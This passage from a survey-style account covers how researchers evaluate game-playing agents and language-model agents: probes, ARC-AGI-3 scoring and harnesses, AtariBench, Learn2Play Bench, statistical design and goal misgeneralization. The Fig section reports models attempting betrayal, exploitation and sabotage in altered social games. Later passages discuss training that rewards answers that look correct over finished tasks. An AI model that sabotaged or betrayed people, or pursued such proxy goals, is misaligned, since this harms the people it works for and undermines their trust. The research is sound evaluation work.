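This research depended on exact knowledge of the game at almost every stage. The probes needed a correct label for every square, which the researchers had only because they could record everything the agent went on to do. In a game with random events, a label would describe only one possible future, and a probe could be wrong about it even if the agent had planned well. The researchers also knew from the rules that some early plans were impossible. Without that knowledge, they could not have told whether the agent was correcting a mistake or just switching plans. They also had to know both routes in advance for the steering experiments.

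Bush and colleagues also had to guess what kind of plan to look for. Sokoban made this easier because its rules are local and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. They suggest how the approach might test for deliberate tunnelling in Breakout. A probe would try to read from the network's activations which bricks the agent will remove with its next ten hits. The researchers would check whether the predicted bricks gradually formed a hole through the wall, then edit the activations to move the hole. If the agent dug in the new place, that would be much better evidence of a plan than seeing a ball go through a gap.

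## Unfamiliar games for language-model agents

Almost all the agents described so far learned one game by playing it for millions of steps, and researchers had access to their networks. A commercial language model, by contrast, may have been trained on manuals and walkthroughs for a game before its first move. Outside researchers usually access it through the developer's servers, which return text but no activations, so they cannot probe or edit it as researchers did with the Sokoban agents. It also plays through a *harness*, the software that shows it the game, manages its memory and passes on its actions, so its score depends on both the model and the harness.

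### Colours that nobody had mentioned

Outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on, but its answers sometimes give a hint. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an example from an earlier set of tests, in which models receive puzzles about coloured grids as grids of numbers. When the foundation checked Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on these puzzles, the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta. The puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

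The model's training had evidently included such puzzles, though not necessarily the ones in the test, which the foundation keeps private. A model trained on enough similar puzzles can solve new ones with less of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it.

### Games without instructions

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new games released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise cover only how to reply. The model has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

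The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on ideas that people hardly need to learn, for example that objects persist, collide and fall. The public names are four-character codes, because a descriptive title might reveal the goal.

The team treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If each solution takes 200 lines, for example, a pair fails only when a program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both games. This test catches near-duplicates but allows considerable overlap. It compares the new games only with one another, so their novelty relative to older games depends mainly on the designers' judgement.

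25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less with them. The foundation also mapped the positions a player can reach to measure how often random play succeeds, and aimed for at most one success in 10,000 attempts at a level. First levels are deliberately easy, though, and random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

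### Counting actions against people

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means at least two testers solved each one, which is much weaker than saying that a typical person solves them all.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

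*level score* = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 50 earns 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, though no game can score above 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first level, takes twice the baseline number of actions on the second and completes no others scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25%) / 15, or 10%.

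The foundation counts actions because a player can sometimes win without understanding a game. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination. Under this formula, such a search gets a low score even when it succeeds.

To limit costs, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so a model stopped on one level presumably also misses the later ones, which it might have played well.

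At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In five-level games, an agent that finished only the first level of each at the human pace would score 6.7%, so these models were mostly failing at the tutorial levels.

### One model, two harnesses

By September 2026, the best score had risen from 0.50% to 62.7%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same day, the model scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), dated 3 September, reports both results.

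A language model retains nothing from earlier requests unless that material is sent again with the new one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*.

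In the Standard harness, a model must work out again anything it forgot to write down, which probably explains why the better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. Most of its failures in the Standard harness therefore seem to be due to memory rather than an inability to work out the rules. The adapter changes two things, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

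OpenAI had reported the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction.

Astra's 62.7% is the right score to compare with those of other companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions, though it partly measures how well a model takes notes. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with OpenAI's own memory management, and is comparable only with scores from harnesses that offer something similar. The Next Web points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

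The foundation objects to special harnesses mainly because people can build their own insights about the games into them. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about any game, so it would be wrong to dismiss the higher score as the product of human help. The people who set the baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier.

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That figure must be for Astra with the adapter, since a model that did so well on that many levels would score higher than 62.7%.

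A model's score is harder to interpret when the harness was built around particular games. A team at Duke University built a harness that let models run Python code to search the record of their own play. In a variant of one public game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, so the model could evidently read the grid and use the controls. In another public game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

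*VISTA* (2026), a preprint from October, tests a visual harness with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. Scores on these games are not comparable with Astra's. The foundation keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard and has released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

### Thirty seconds of Atari

Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to give every model the rules and test something else. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this with 20 Atari games and models that accept images. Each model receives instructions, some recent frames and the current screen, then writes a short thought and between one and ten actions. The game pauses until the model responds, so slow models are not at a disadvantage. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can follow moving objects and act in time. Agents trained on the individual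 game usually did better than even the best models, ranking first in 14 of the 16 games where the team could compare them.

Atari games normally end when the player runs out of lives. The team first let models play to that point, but cautious models got more time to score, so the results depended partly on how much risk a model took. They now stop every run after 30 seconds of play and restart the game at once if it ends early.

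They use Phoenix, a shooting game, to illustrate the problem, adding a warning that avoiding bombs was "the top priority". They also classified 100 samples of each model's written reasoning under each prompt as focused on reward, focused on survival or, in a few cases, neutral.

| Model and prompt | Focused on reward | Focused on survival | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 76 | 19 | 177.9 |
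| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with warning | 68 | 25 | 195.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | 59 | 34 | 239.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with warning | 80 | 16 | 243.8 |

Fu and colleagues say that the warning made Flash more focused on survival and raised its score, but both changes are small. In a similar batch of 30 runs, Flash's average had a standard error of 19.5 points, which is larger than the 17.5-point rise here. The clearest change in the table is in Pro, whose reasoning mentioned survival about half as often after the warning. The samples record what the models wrote, so counting how often they dodged or how long they lived would have been a better test of whether their behaviour changed.

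The fixed period is still a sensible choice, since it gives every model the same time to score. It also made results steadier. In Demon Attack, the standard deviation of Flash's scores fell from 36.3 to 13.7, although lower scores overall account for part of that drop. However, the benchmark no longer measures caution well, because a player that dies starts again.

AtariBench also shows that keeping more history can make a model play worse. In the second half of its Breakout runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to do nothing in 48.8% of its turns when its prompt contained the whole record of play, but in only 0.7% when the prompt contained a short selection of recent and rewarded moments. The adapter's success with Astra is therefore no reason to expect every model to benefit from a longer memory.

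### Knowing a rule and scoring well

Prior knowledge is meant to be useless in ARC-AGI-3, but it is misleading in some of the games in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). One of the benchmark's 20 text games is set in an office, where working hard does not help the player get promoted but stealing a colleague's lunch does. The player sees a goal and a list of possible actions, and can learn the hidden rules only from what happens. It plays each game five times, or ten if the game is hard, and may use what it learned in earlier attempts.

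One version of the agent forgot everything between episodes, to check that improvement came from experience. With three models, this version improved by less than one point or got worse, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for very good play. When the model Kimi K3 received the full record of earlier episodes instead, it gained 16.9 points between the first few episodes and the last few.

A good or rising score does not show which rules a player has found, so Li and colleagues list target rules for each game and search the logs for evidence of them, separately from the scores. For the same reason, they assigned no labels for rule discovery to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, two of the best scorers. The separation is incomplete because they also count successful play as evidence in 15 of the games, so they do not combine the labels into an overall rate.

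In Haunted Inn, the player must assign rooms to guests without breaking certain taboos. Claude Opus 5 wrote down the relevant taboos correctly, but it chose each room to suit the current guest, which left no safe room for the last one. In the next episode, it kept suitable rooms free. An evaluator who saw only the score from the first episode might have concluded that it had not learned the rules.

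A player can also succeed by remembering what worked without knowing why. To detect this, the team changed the characters, menus or layouts between episodes in half the games while keeping the rules the same. As a control, agents also played those games with nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode in the unchanged versions but only 2.23 in the changed ones. For Opus 5, the figures were 4.10 and 3.51.

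The office game is a more direct test. Each boss likes different actions, which the player can infer from the objects on the boss's desk. In the tenth episode, three models faced the same new bosses with a limit of 30 actions. Opus 5 used the clues it had learned and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tried actions on each boss to see what worked and scored 67, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used one test action on each boss and scored 84. This is a single episode, but the models' choices are better evidence of what they had learned than an average score would be.

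### People and agents in the same games

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The table compares them with two models, each run in a general-purpose harness (OpenCode) and in its developer's own (Claude Code or Codex). "Peak" is the best episode, and "gain" is the improvement from the first few episodes to the last few.

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
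| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Average of all people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

Li and colleagues stress that the best human players reach higher peaks than any agent. But the top human row takes the highest peak in each game, each from a different player, while the agents' peaks are averages over three attempts. The average human player did worse than every agent configuration except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. The human players, who were students, also had to play without writing code, whereas some agents wrote code to work out the rules of a hidden machine.

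The harness matters here too. Sol in Codex almost matches Opus 5 in OpenCode, although it is 17.5 points behind when both use OpenCode.

The researchers also compared how the two groups played, using the top three people in each fixed game and several agents based on Opus 5. People varied their play more, with an average similarity between one episode's actions and the next of 0.54, compared with 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, people set a personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time. The human figure is based on only 39 drops, and these people were selected for their high peak scores, so they are bound to have set more personal bests than most.

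People did better than agents in games that required new strategies, such as GemForge, where players combine ingredients to make gems, but worse in games that required long sequences of steps or exact calculation. In the hidden-machine game, two of the best human players had almost stopped testing the machine by the fourth episode. It is unclear from the logs whether they were confident, bored or frustrated.

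### Altered social games

The games described so far test skill and learning. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), a preprint from the company Fleet AI, uses text games to test social behaviour such as betrayal and sabotage. Its system takes a description of a behaviour and uses language models to find or invent games in which that behaviour might benefit the player. The models may change the rules, the opponents or what the player is told.

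Five models played the altered games. They also played the original game where it was a valid control, but only 60 of the 177 scenarios based on existing games had one. On average, the changes raised the share of episodes in which a model attempted the target behaviour by 10.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.2 to 18.1). Among individual behaviours, only exploitation and sabotage clearly increased, and covert coordination did not increase at all. Nearly all the scenarios combined several kinds of change, so the average cannot show which kind was responsible.

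Deciding whether an episode contains a betrayal is harder than counting actions. A language model judges the transcript, and a program checks facts such as payoffs in the game's record. If the program finds a betrayal, the episode counts as one even if the model found none. Otherwise the model's judgement stands, because many real betrayals leave no trace that a simple check can detect. The program can therefore correct the model when it misses a betrayal, but not when it reports one that didn't happen.

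The judge agreed with human reviewers in 49 of 57 cases from existing games, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other (17 of 20). The judge and a reviewer can agree on a label and still be wrong about what caused the behavior. In one invented game, a player mistook the number of players in a berth for a payoff and concluded that an ally had betrayed it. Its later attempts to recruit partners resulted from that mistake, so they are poor evidence of a general tendency to conspire.

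### Can a model's words replace a look inside?

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's activations, so the closest substitute is what the model writes, which can be informative. The colour names in Gemini's reasoning revealed prior knowledge that could not have been seen from a score. In GemForge, Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after one combination failed, then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. Anyone who read that note could have predicted the repetition.

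But what a model writes can also disagree with how it plays. In one Atari game, GPT-5.4 wrote that no shark was visible when a white one was on the screen, yet its moves and shots were reasonable. In other cases, a model described a sensible plan and then did something else. Fu and colleagues accept that a model's stated reason may not fully explain its action. Their survival warning also suggests this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about survival half as often but scored almost the same.

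The absence of a rule from an agent's log is also unreliable evidence that the agent hasn't learned it. Li and colleagues warn that brief logs, especially from GPT-5.6 Sol, can leave a rule unconfirmed even when the model is using it successfully. Astra scored 96.7% with little or no separate reasoning, in a harness that preserves reasoning in a form outsiders cannot read.

People's explanations of their own play may be incomplete too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) has people think aloud while they play ARC-AGI-3 and offers their reports for comparison with public records of models' play. This comparison can reveal differences between the stated aims of people and models, but it only compares one kind of report with another.

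Written reasoning, like a saliency map, is therefore best treated as a source of claims to test. Games make some of these tests easy. According to ARC Prize, Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand. An evaluator could check those rules against the game's program. The evaluator could also test whether the model relies on them by changing one rule in the notes that the harness sends back and seeing whether the model's next moves change to match.

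Existing experiments have done this only crudely, by removing whole categories of text. When Fu and colleagues removed information about points and lost lives from the text given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average score in Breakout fell from 2.3 to 1.5, partly because it did not serve a new ball when it had to. So text that a harness feeds back to a model can affect its play, but an explanation that is never fed back may not.

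Even a precise edit would test only what the model had written down. The Sokoban agents produced no text, and researchers found their plans by reading activations. The study of GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes used the same approach to find how a language model represented the maze, which was possible because OpenAI had made the model's weights public. With a closed model, only the developer can look for knowledge that never appears in the text.

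## What a good test bed must measure and exclude

An evaluator who cannot look inside a model can only test its behaviour, and a badly designed test can seem to support almost any description of an agent. The games covered so far suggest nine requirements, five about what to measure and four about what to exclude.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Measure what happened in each episode as well as the return | A return of zero can mean that the agent died, got stuck or competently went somewhere else |
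| Measure skill separately from goal | In Pong, an agent that follows the wrong paddle and one that is merely confused can lose by the same score |
| Measure how often an agent succeeds by accident | An agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them |
| Calculate the best achievable play | A mouse earns nothing if walls enclose the cheese, however well it plays |
| Measure how much training runs differ | The random seed alone can reverse an agent's preference |
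| Exclude memorised moves and levels | An agent can score highly by repeating what worked before |
| Exclude cues that always occur together | If the coin is always at the end of the level, nobody can tell which of the two the agent pursues |
| Exclude interventions that the game ignores | In Amidar, an enemy that the experimenter moves jumps back to its timetable on the next frame |
| Exclude hypotheses chosen on the test data | Any large set of results contains some striking patterns by chance |

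### Measuring more than success

In the 2018 Breakout tests, Tosch and colleagues counted both a lost ball and a timeout as failures. An agent that missed the ball was therefore scored the same as one that bounced it up and down until time ran out. Brown and Young separated such cases in their mazes by counting "neither object" as a separate outcome.

An average can also hide how skilled an agent is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out this weakness in their own measure of skill, the average length of an episode. Suppose an agent solves 60% of mazes in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest until the 500-step limit. Its average is about 200 steps, which looks worse than random play, although its median is 4. They found this rarely happened, but an evaluator can avoid it by recording the success rate and the length of successful routes separately.

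If a game records its full state, an evaluator can also score an agent on goals that played no part in its training, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did with reaching the corner in the cheese maze. The evaluator can score the same agent on a whole list of proxy goals without training it further.

### Moves learned by heart

The original Atari console had no source of random numbers. In the first versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, every game started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore do well by finding a good sequence of actions and repeating it without looking at the screen.

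*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested the Brute, a program designed to store every sequence of actions and observations it has encountered, follow the best one found so far, and occasionally try a random action to find a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The researchers' remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step, the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's chosen one. A new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time, and later than that 6% of the time. A memorised sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, has a 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, chance of being carried out entirely on time. An agent that watches the screen can see when an action was delayed and adjust.

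The table shows average scores for the Brute and DQN, each after 50 million frames of learning with or without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the ordinary versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed.

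Other kinds of randomness work less well than sticky actions. Making the agent wait for a random number of steps at the start has no effect in Freeway, and the Brute still does well in other games because everything after the start remains predictable. Replacing some actions with random ones can be unfair. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, an agent can lose a life through one wrong hop. With sticky actions, it can avoid this by no longer pressing a direction before it reaches the edge.

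Sticky actions can also hurt the performance of agents that do watch the screen. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for training agents, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger variant called Rainbow. Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

### Levels learned by heart

An agent can also memorise whole levels, and sticky actions do little to prevent this. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites maze experiments where agents memorised their training levels despite sticky actions and random starting positions. The only reliable check is to test agents on levels they have never played.

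The same paper shows how much difference this makes in CoinRun. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels, repeated each training run five times, and tested every agent over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the share of levels completed by agents with the better of two network designs.

| Number of training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
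| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An evaluator who saw only the training scores would have picked the agents trained on 100 levels as the best, although they did worst on new levels. The number of training levels that agents need also depends on the game. In a maze game where agents saw only their surroundings, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes but only 68% of new ones. The gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

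Removing detail from the observation does not stop an agent from memorising levels. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) describes an agent with memory that saw only its own position, not the walls or the goal. It memorised its 128 training mazes, but in new mazes it never did better than it had before training.

Testing on new levels does not reveal proxies, however. CoinRun's generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of the new levels too, so an agent could complete 98.3% of them without having learned to seek coins. To separate two cues, a researcher has to think of both and then build levels that the generator never produces. Langosco and colleagues separated an object from its usual place in one maze game and a colour from a shape in another, but neither test would have revealed a preference for the nearest object, for example.

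### Checking the test itself

To check whether the game ignores a change, an experimenter can make the change, run the game for a few steps and read the state again. Tosch and colleagues discovered this problem in Amidar only by watching the enemies closely. The experimenter can also run a scripted player whose success depends on the change. For example, if the experimenter moves the coin and a script that walks to the new position earns no reward, the test is faulty.

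Choosing a hypothesis because the test data happen to support it is harder to avoid. If an evaluator tries 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of looking true, the chance that at least one will look true is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Across the 276 pairs of objects that Brown and Young tested, an agent with no preferences would appear to have about 14. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests stricter thresholds for such cases. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so 5% becomes about 0.02% for 276 pairs.

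A better safeguard is to choose hypotheses on one set of agents and levels and test them on another. The same applies to choosing an agent. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that an agent's best training score overestimates its ability, because a peak is partly luck, and that evaluating the agent again independently removes this bias.

### Many runs or many episodes

Two kinds of chance affect an average result. Episodes differ because levels and events differ, and agents differ because their training runs did. Suppose an evaluator trains *S* agents and tests each for *E* episodes. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is

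√(σ²<sub>run</sub> / *S* + σ²<sub>episode</sub> / (*S* × *E*))

Here σ<sub>run</sub> is the standard deviation between agents' true averages, and σ²<sub>episode</sub> is the variance between episodes of the same agent. More episodes per agent shrink only the second term, while more agents shrink both.

For example, suppose agents choose a gem over a line half the time on average, but agents vary widely, with σ<sub>run</sub> = 0.30. A yes-or-no result that averages one half has a total variance of 0.25. Differences between agents account for 0.30², or 0.09, which leaves 0.16 for σ²<sub>episode</sub>. The table shows what different experiments would achieve.

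| Agents | Episodes each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.048 |

Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each takes as many episodes as testing one for 1,000, but the standard error is a third as large. However, training an agent usually takes far more compute than testing it, which is the main reason to use a game small enough to train many agents.

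The formula assumes that episodes are independent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested all their agents on the same 1,000 levels. This makes comparisons fairer, but any peculiarity of those levels affects every agent in the same way. Such peculiarities hardly matter with 1,000 levels but could with ten.

### Averages and intervals

A single failed training run, like the ACKTR run in Breakout, can distort an average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. If eight agents score 1, 350, 360, 370, 380, 390, 400 and 410, the ordinary mean is 333, lower than seven of the eight scores. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle four, 375.

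The interquartile mean works well for comparing the skill of training methods but can mislead when the question is what goals agents have learned. Suppose six of eight agents always choose the gem and two always choose the line. The interquartile mean discards the two lowest and two highest scores, so it is 100% for the gem and leaves out both agents that prefer the line. A test of goals should show each agent's result separately.

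An average also needs an interval that shows how uncertain it is. A *bootstrap* interval uses the observed scores to imitate repeating the experiment:

1. From the *S* agents, draw *S* at random, allowing the same agent to come up more than once.
2. Calculate the average, or whichever summary is of interest, for the agents drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

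The first step must draw agents rather than episodes, because drawing from one agent's 1,000 episodes would give a narrow interval that leaves out the differences between agents.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games to find out how many runs are enough. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but reliable with ten. However, the intervals pooled all 26 games, so ten runs per game gave 260 scores. The researchers warn that the bootstrap is less useful for a single game with few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default but notes that it usually needs more data than the traditional interval based on Student's *t* distribution, which is a better choice when the scores fit its assumptions.

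Published comparisons often ignore this uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues examined claims that one algorithm improved on another on the Procgen games, and estimated the probability that the supposedly better algorithm would win on a randomly chosen game. The probability was only 50 to 70% for several claims, and 40 to 50% for one.

Even a long perfect record leaves the true rate uncertain. The CoinRun agent passed through the end wall in all 114 episodes, but if its true rate of stopping were *q*, the chance of seeing no stops would be (1 − *q*)<sup>114</sup>. This chance is 5% when *q* is about 2.6%, so a stopping rate of up to about 2.6% is compatible with the data at the usual 95% level. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

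The same calculation applies to training runs, where the samples are usually much smaller. If ten agents out of ten run past the coin, up to 26% of such training runs might still produce an agent that does something else. An outlier that occurs once in 512 agents, like those in the mazes with coloured objects, would have only an 18% chance of appearing among 100 agents.

### One complete design

Suppose agents learn to reach a blue ring in small random mazes, and the ring is always in the right half. A designer wants to know what the agents have learned to pursue. The obvious candidates are rings, blue things, the right half of the maze and the nearest object. The agents might also lose their skill when the mazes look unfamiliar.

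Each test maze contains a red ring and a blue square, one on each side of the middle column, where the agent starts. The ring is on the right in half the mazes and on the left in the other half. In both groups, the ring is the nearer object to the agent as often as the square is. This gives four kinds of maze, and each hypothesis predicts a different pattern across them.

| Hypothesis | Ring right, nearer | Ring right, farther | Ring left, nearer | Ring left, farther | Result that would refute it |
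|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | Ring | Ring | Ring | Ring | Ring first in fewer than 75 of 100 mazes of any kind |
| Blue things | Square | Square | Square | Square | Square first in fewer than 75 of 100 mazes of any kind |
| Right half | Ring | Ring | Square | Square | Left-hand object first in more than 25 of 100 mazes of any kind |
| Nearest object | Ring | Square | Ring | Square | Farther object first in more than 25 of 100 mazes of any kind |
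| Lost skill | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Either object within twice the shortest route in at least 90 of 100 mazes of every kind |

Pooling the four kinds of maze would make it impossible to distinguish "right half" from "nearest object", or either from choosing at random, because all three predict the ring in half of all mazes.

Several controls are necessary:

- **The original blue ring alone in new mazes, on the right.** This measures skill. If agents do well in training mazes but not here, they have memorised levels.
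- **The blue ring alone on the left.** An agent that pursues the right half should not go there.
- **The red ring alone and the blue square alone.** An agent that pursues the nearest object should reach both.
- **The blue ring with an invisible object.** The two should occupy the same positions as the pairs in the main test. This measures how often agents touch an object by accident, which may differ between the four kinds of maze.
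- **A scripted player that walks to each object.** This confirms that the game registers contact with both objects in their new positions.
- **A second group of agents trained on a red ring.** These agents choose between a blue ring and a red square, in case the way the game encodes colour makes blue easier to see.

The maze generator should reject any maze where a shortest route to one object passes through the other. If accidents still happen in 10% of episodes, an agent that always seeks the ring would reach it first in about 90 of 100 mazes, well above the threshold of 75. The standard error for one agent over 100 mazes is at most 0.05, so an agent that chose at random would be very unlikely to reach 75. Sticky actions would cause more accidents, and they are unnecessary because a memorised sequence of moves is useless in a new maze.

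Forty agents per group would be reasonable. With the variances used earlier, the standard error of a group's average in one kind of maze would be 0.048. If all 40 agents behaved alike, the 95% upper limit on the share of agents that behave differently would be about 7%. Training 80 agents would take 53 hours on one graphics processor at 40 minutes per agent, the time Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed for their small mazes. The evaluator should set the thresholds using a few extra agents and leave those agents out of the results.

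Some agents will probably not fit any of the five hypotheses. Suppose an agent reaches the ring first in 95%, 60%, 55% and 20% of mazes of the four kinds, in the order of the table. Its pooled share is 57.5%, which looks like a slight preference for rings. But it chose the ring 40 percentage points more often when the ring was on the right, and 35 points more often when the ring was nearer. Side and distance explain most of its behaviour, and a test that varied neither could have made it look like a ring-seeker.

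An agent might also go to the blue square every time and ignore the red ring even when the ring is alone. We cannot tell from its behaviour in these mazes whether it prefers blue or cannot see red. A probe for the ring's position would help, because if the position cannot be read from the network's activations, the agent may not detect the ring.

Even the clearest result would apply only to rings, squares and two colours. To support a broader claim, the evaluator would have to test many more pairs and predict the results for some of them in advance, as Brown and Young did.

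### How far the results carry over

Researchers disagree about how much small games reveal about larger systems, and the evidence varies by finding. Differences between training runs do appear in larger models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite work in several fields where retraining a model with a new seed left its ordinary test score unchanged but altered its results on unfamiliar data. They also cite a similar finding for language models, including outliers on a measure of gender bias. However, these experiments measured predictions rather than what an agent pursues.

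Agents seem to memorise more when images are more realistic. Zhang (2018) reports in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that agents overfitted more when their observations came from natural images. Shortcuts also appear outside games. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention a medical classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

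The internal methods have carried over less completely. Researchers could read much of a maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, but changing a single layer did not redirect the model. Edits had redirected the much smaller Sokoban and cheese-maze networks.

Language-model agents may also learn the wrong goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, explains that training on human feedback may reward answers that look correct instead of ones that complete the task, and that even a small difference between the two can affect many later actions in a long task. One proposed remedy is to reward each step of the model's reasoning. The survey notes that the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The survey reports no experiment that separates such an agent's intended goal from the cues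 that accompanied it in training, as moving the coin does in a video game.

The best argument for expecting the problem in larger systems is that it comes from the training situations, whatever the size of the network. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this kind of ambiguous training, which it calls *goal-environment ambiguity*. In its example, an agent trained on labels that are always correct may learn to give either the correct label or the label the human engineer would give, and training cannot distinguish the two.

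But the argument gives no way to predict which goal an agent will learn, and small games are a poor guide to this. Brown and Young accept that their agents' preference for shape reflects the type of network they used, and they tested only one type, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek worry that their mazes were too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalises meaningfully. Larger systems also train on far more varied material, which may separate cues that appear together in a small game, as a few levels with a moved coin did in CoinRun. A language model may also have learned from its training text that people want the coin, which a maze agent has no way to learn.

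But varied training may not be enough. It separates some cues but introduces many others, and nobody can list all the cues in the training data of a large language model. Brown and Young see their work as a foundation for predicting how several stages of training shape such models. They point to experiments in which further training on new objectives produced unexpected and often worrying behaviour in advanced systems. Those experiments make it plausible that training history matters in large models too, but they do not test whether Brown and Young's method would predict their results.

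Ambiguous training will therefore probably produce unintended goals in some larger systems, but the preferences and failure rates may well differ. The requirements for a good test should carry over best, since accidental success and memorisation can mislead an evaluator whatever the size of the model.

The requirement for multiple training runs will be the hardest to meet. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to retrain the most advanced models many times with different seeds. They warn that a claim about why a model behaves as it does may hold for the version researchers tested but fail if the developer trains the same model again.
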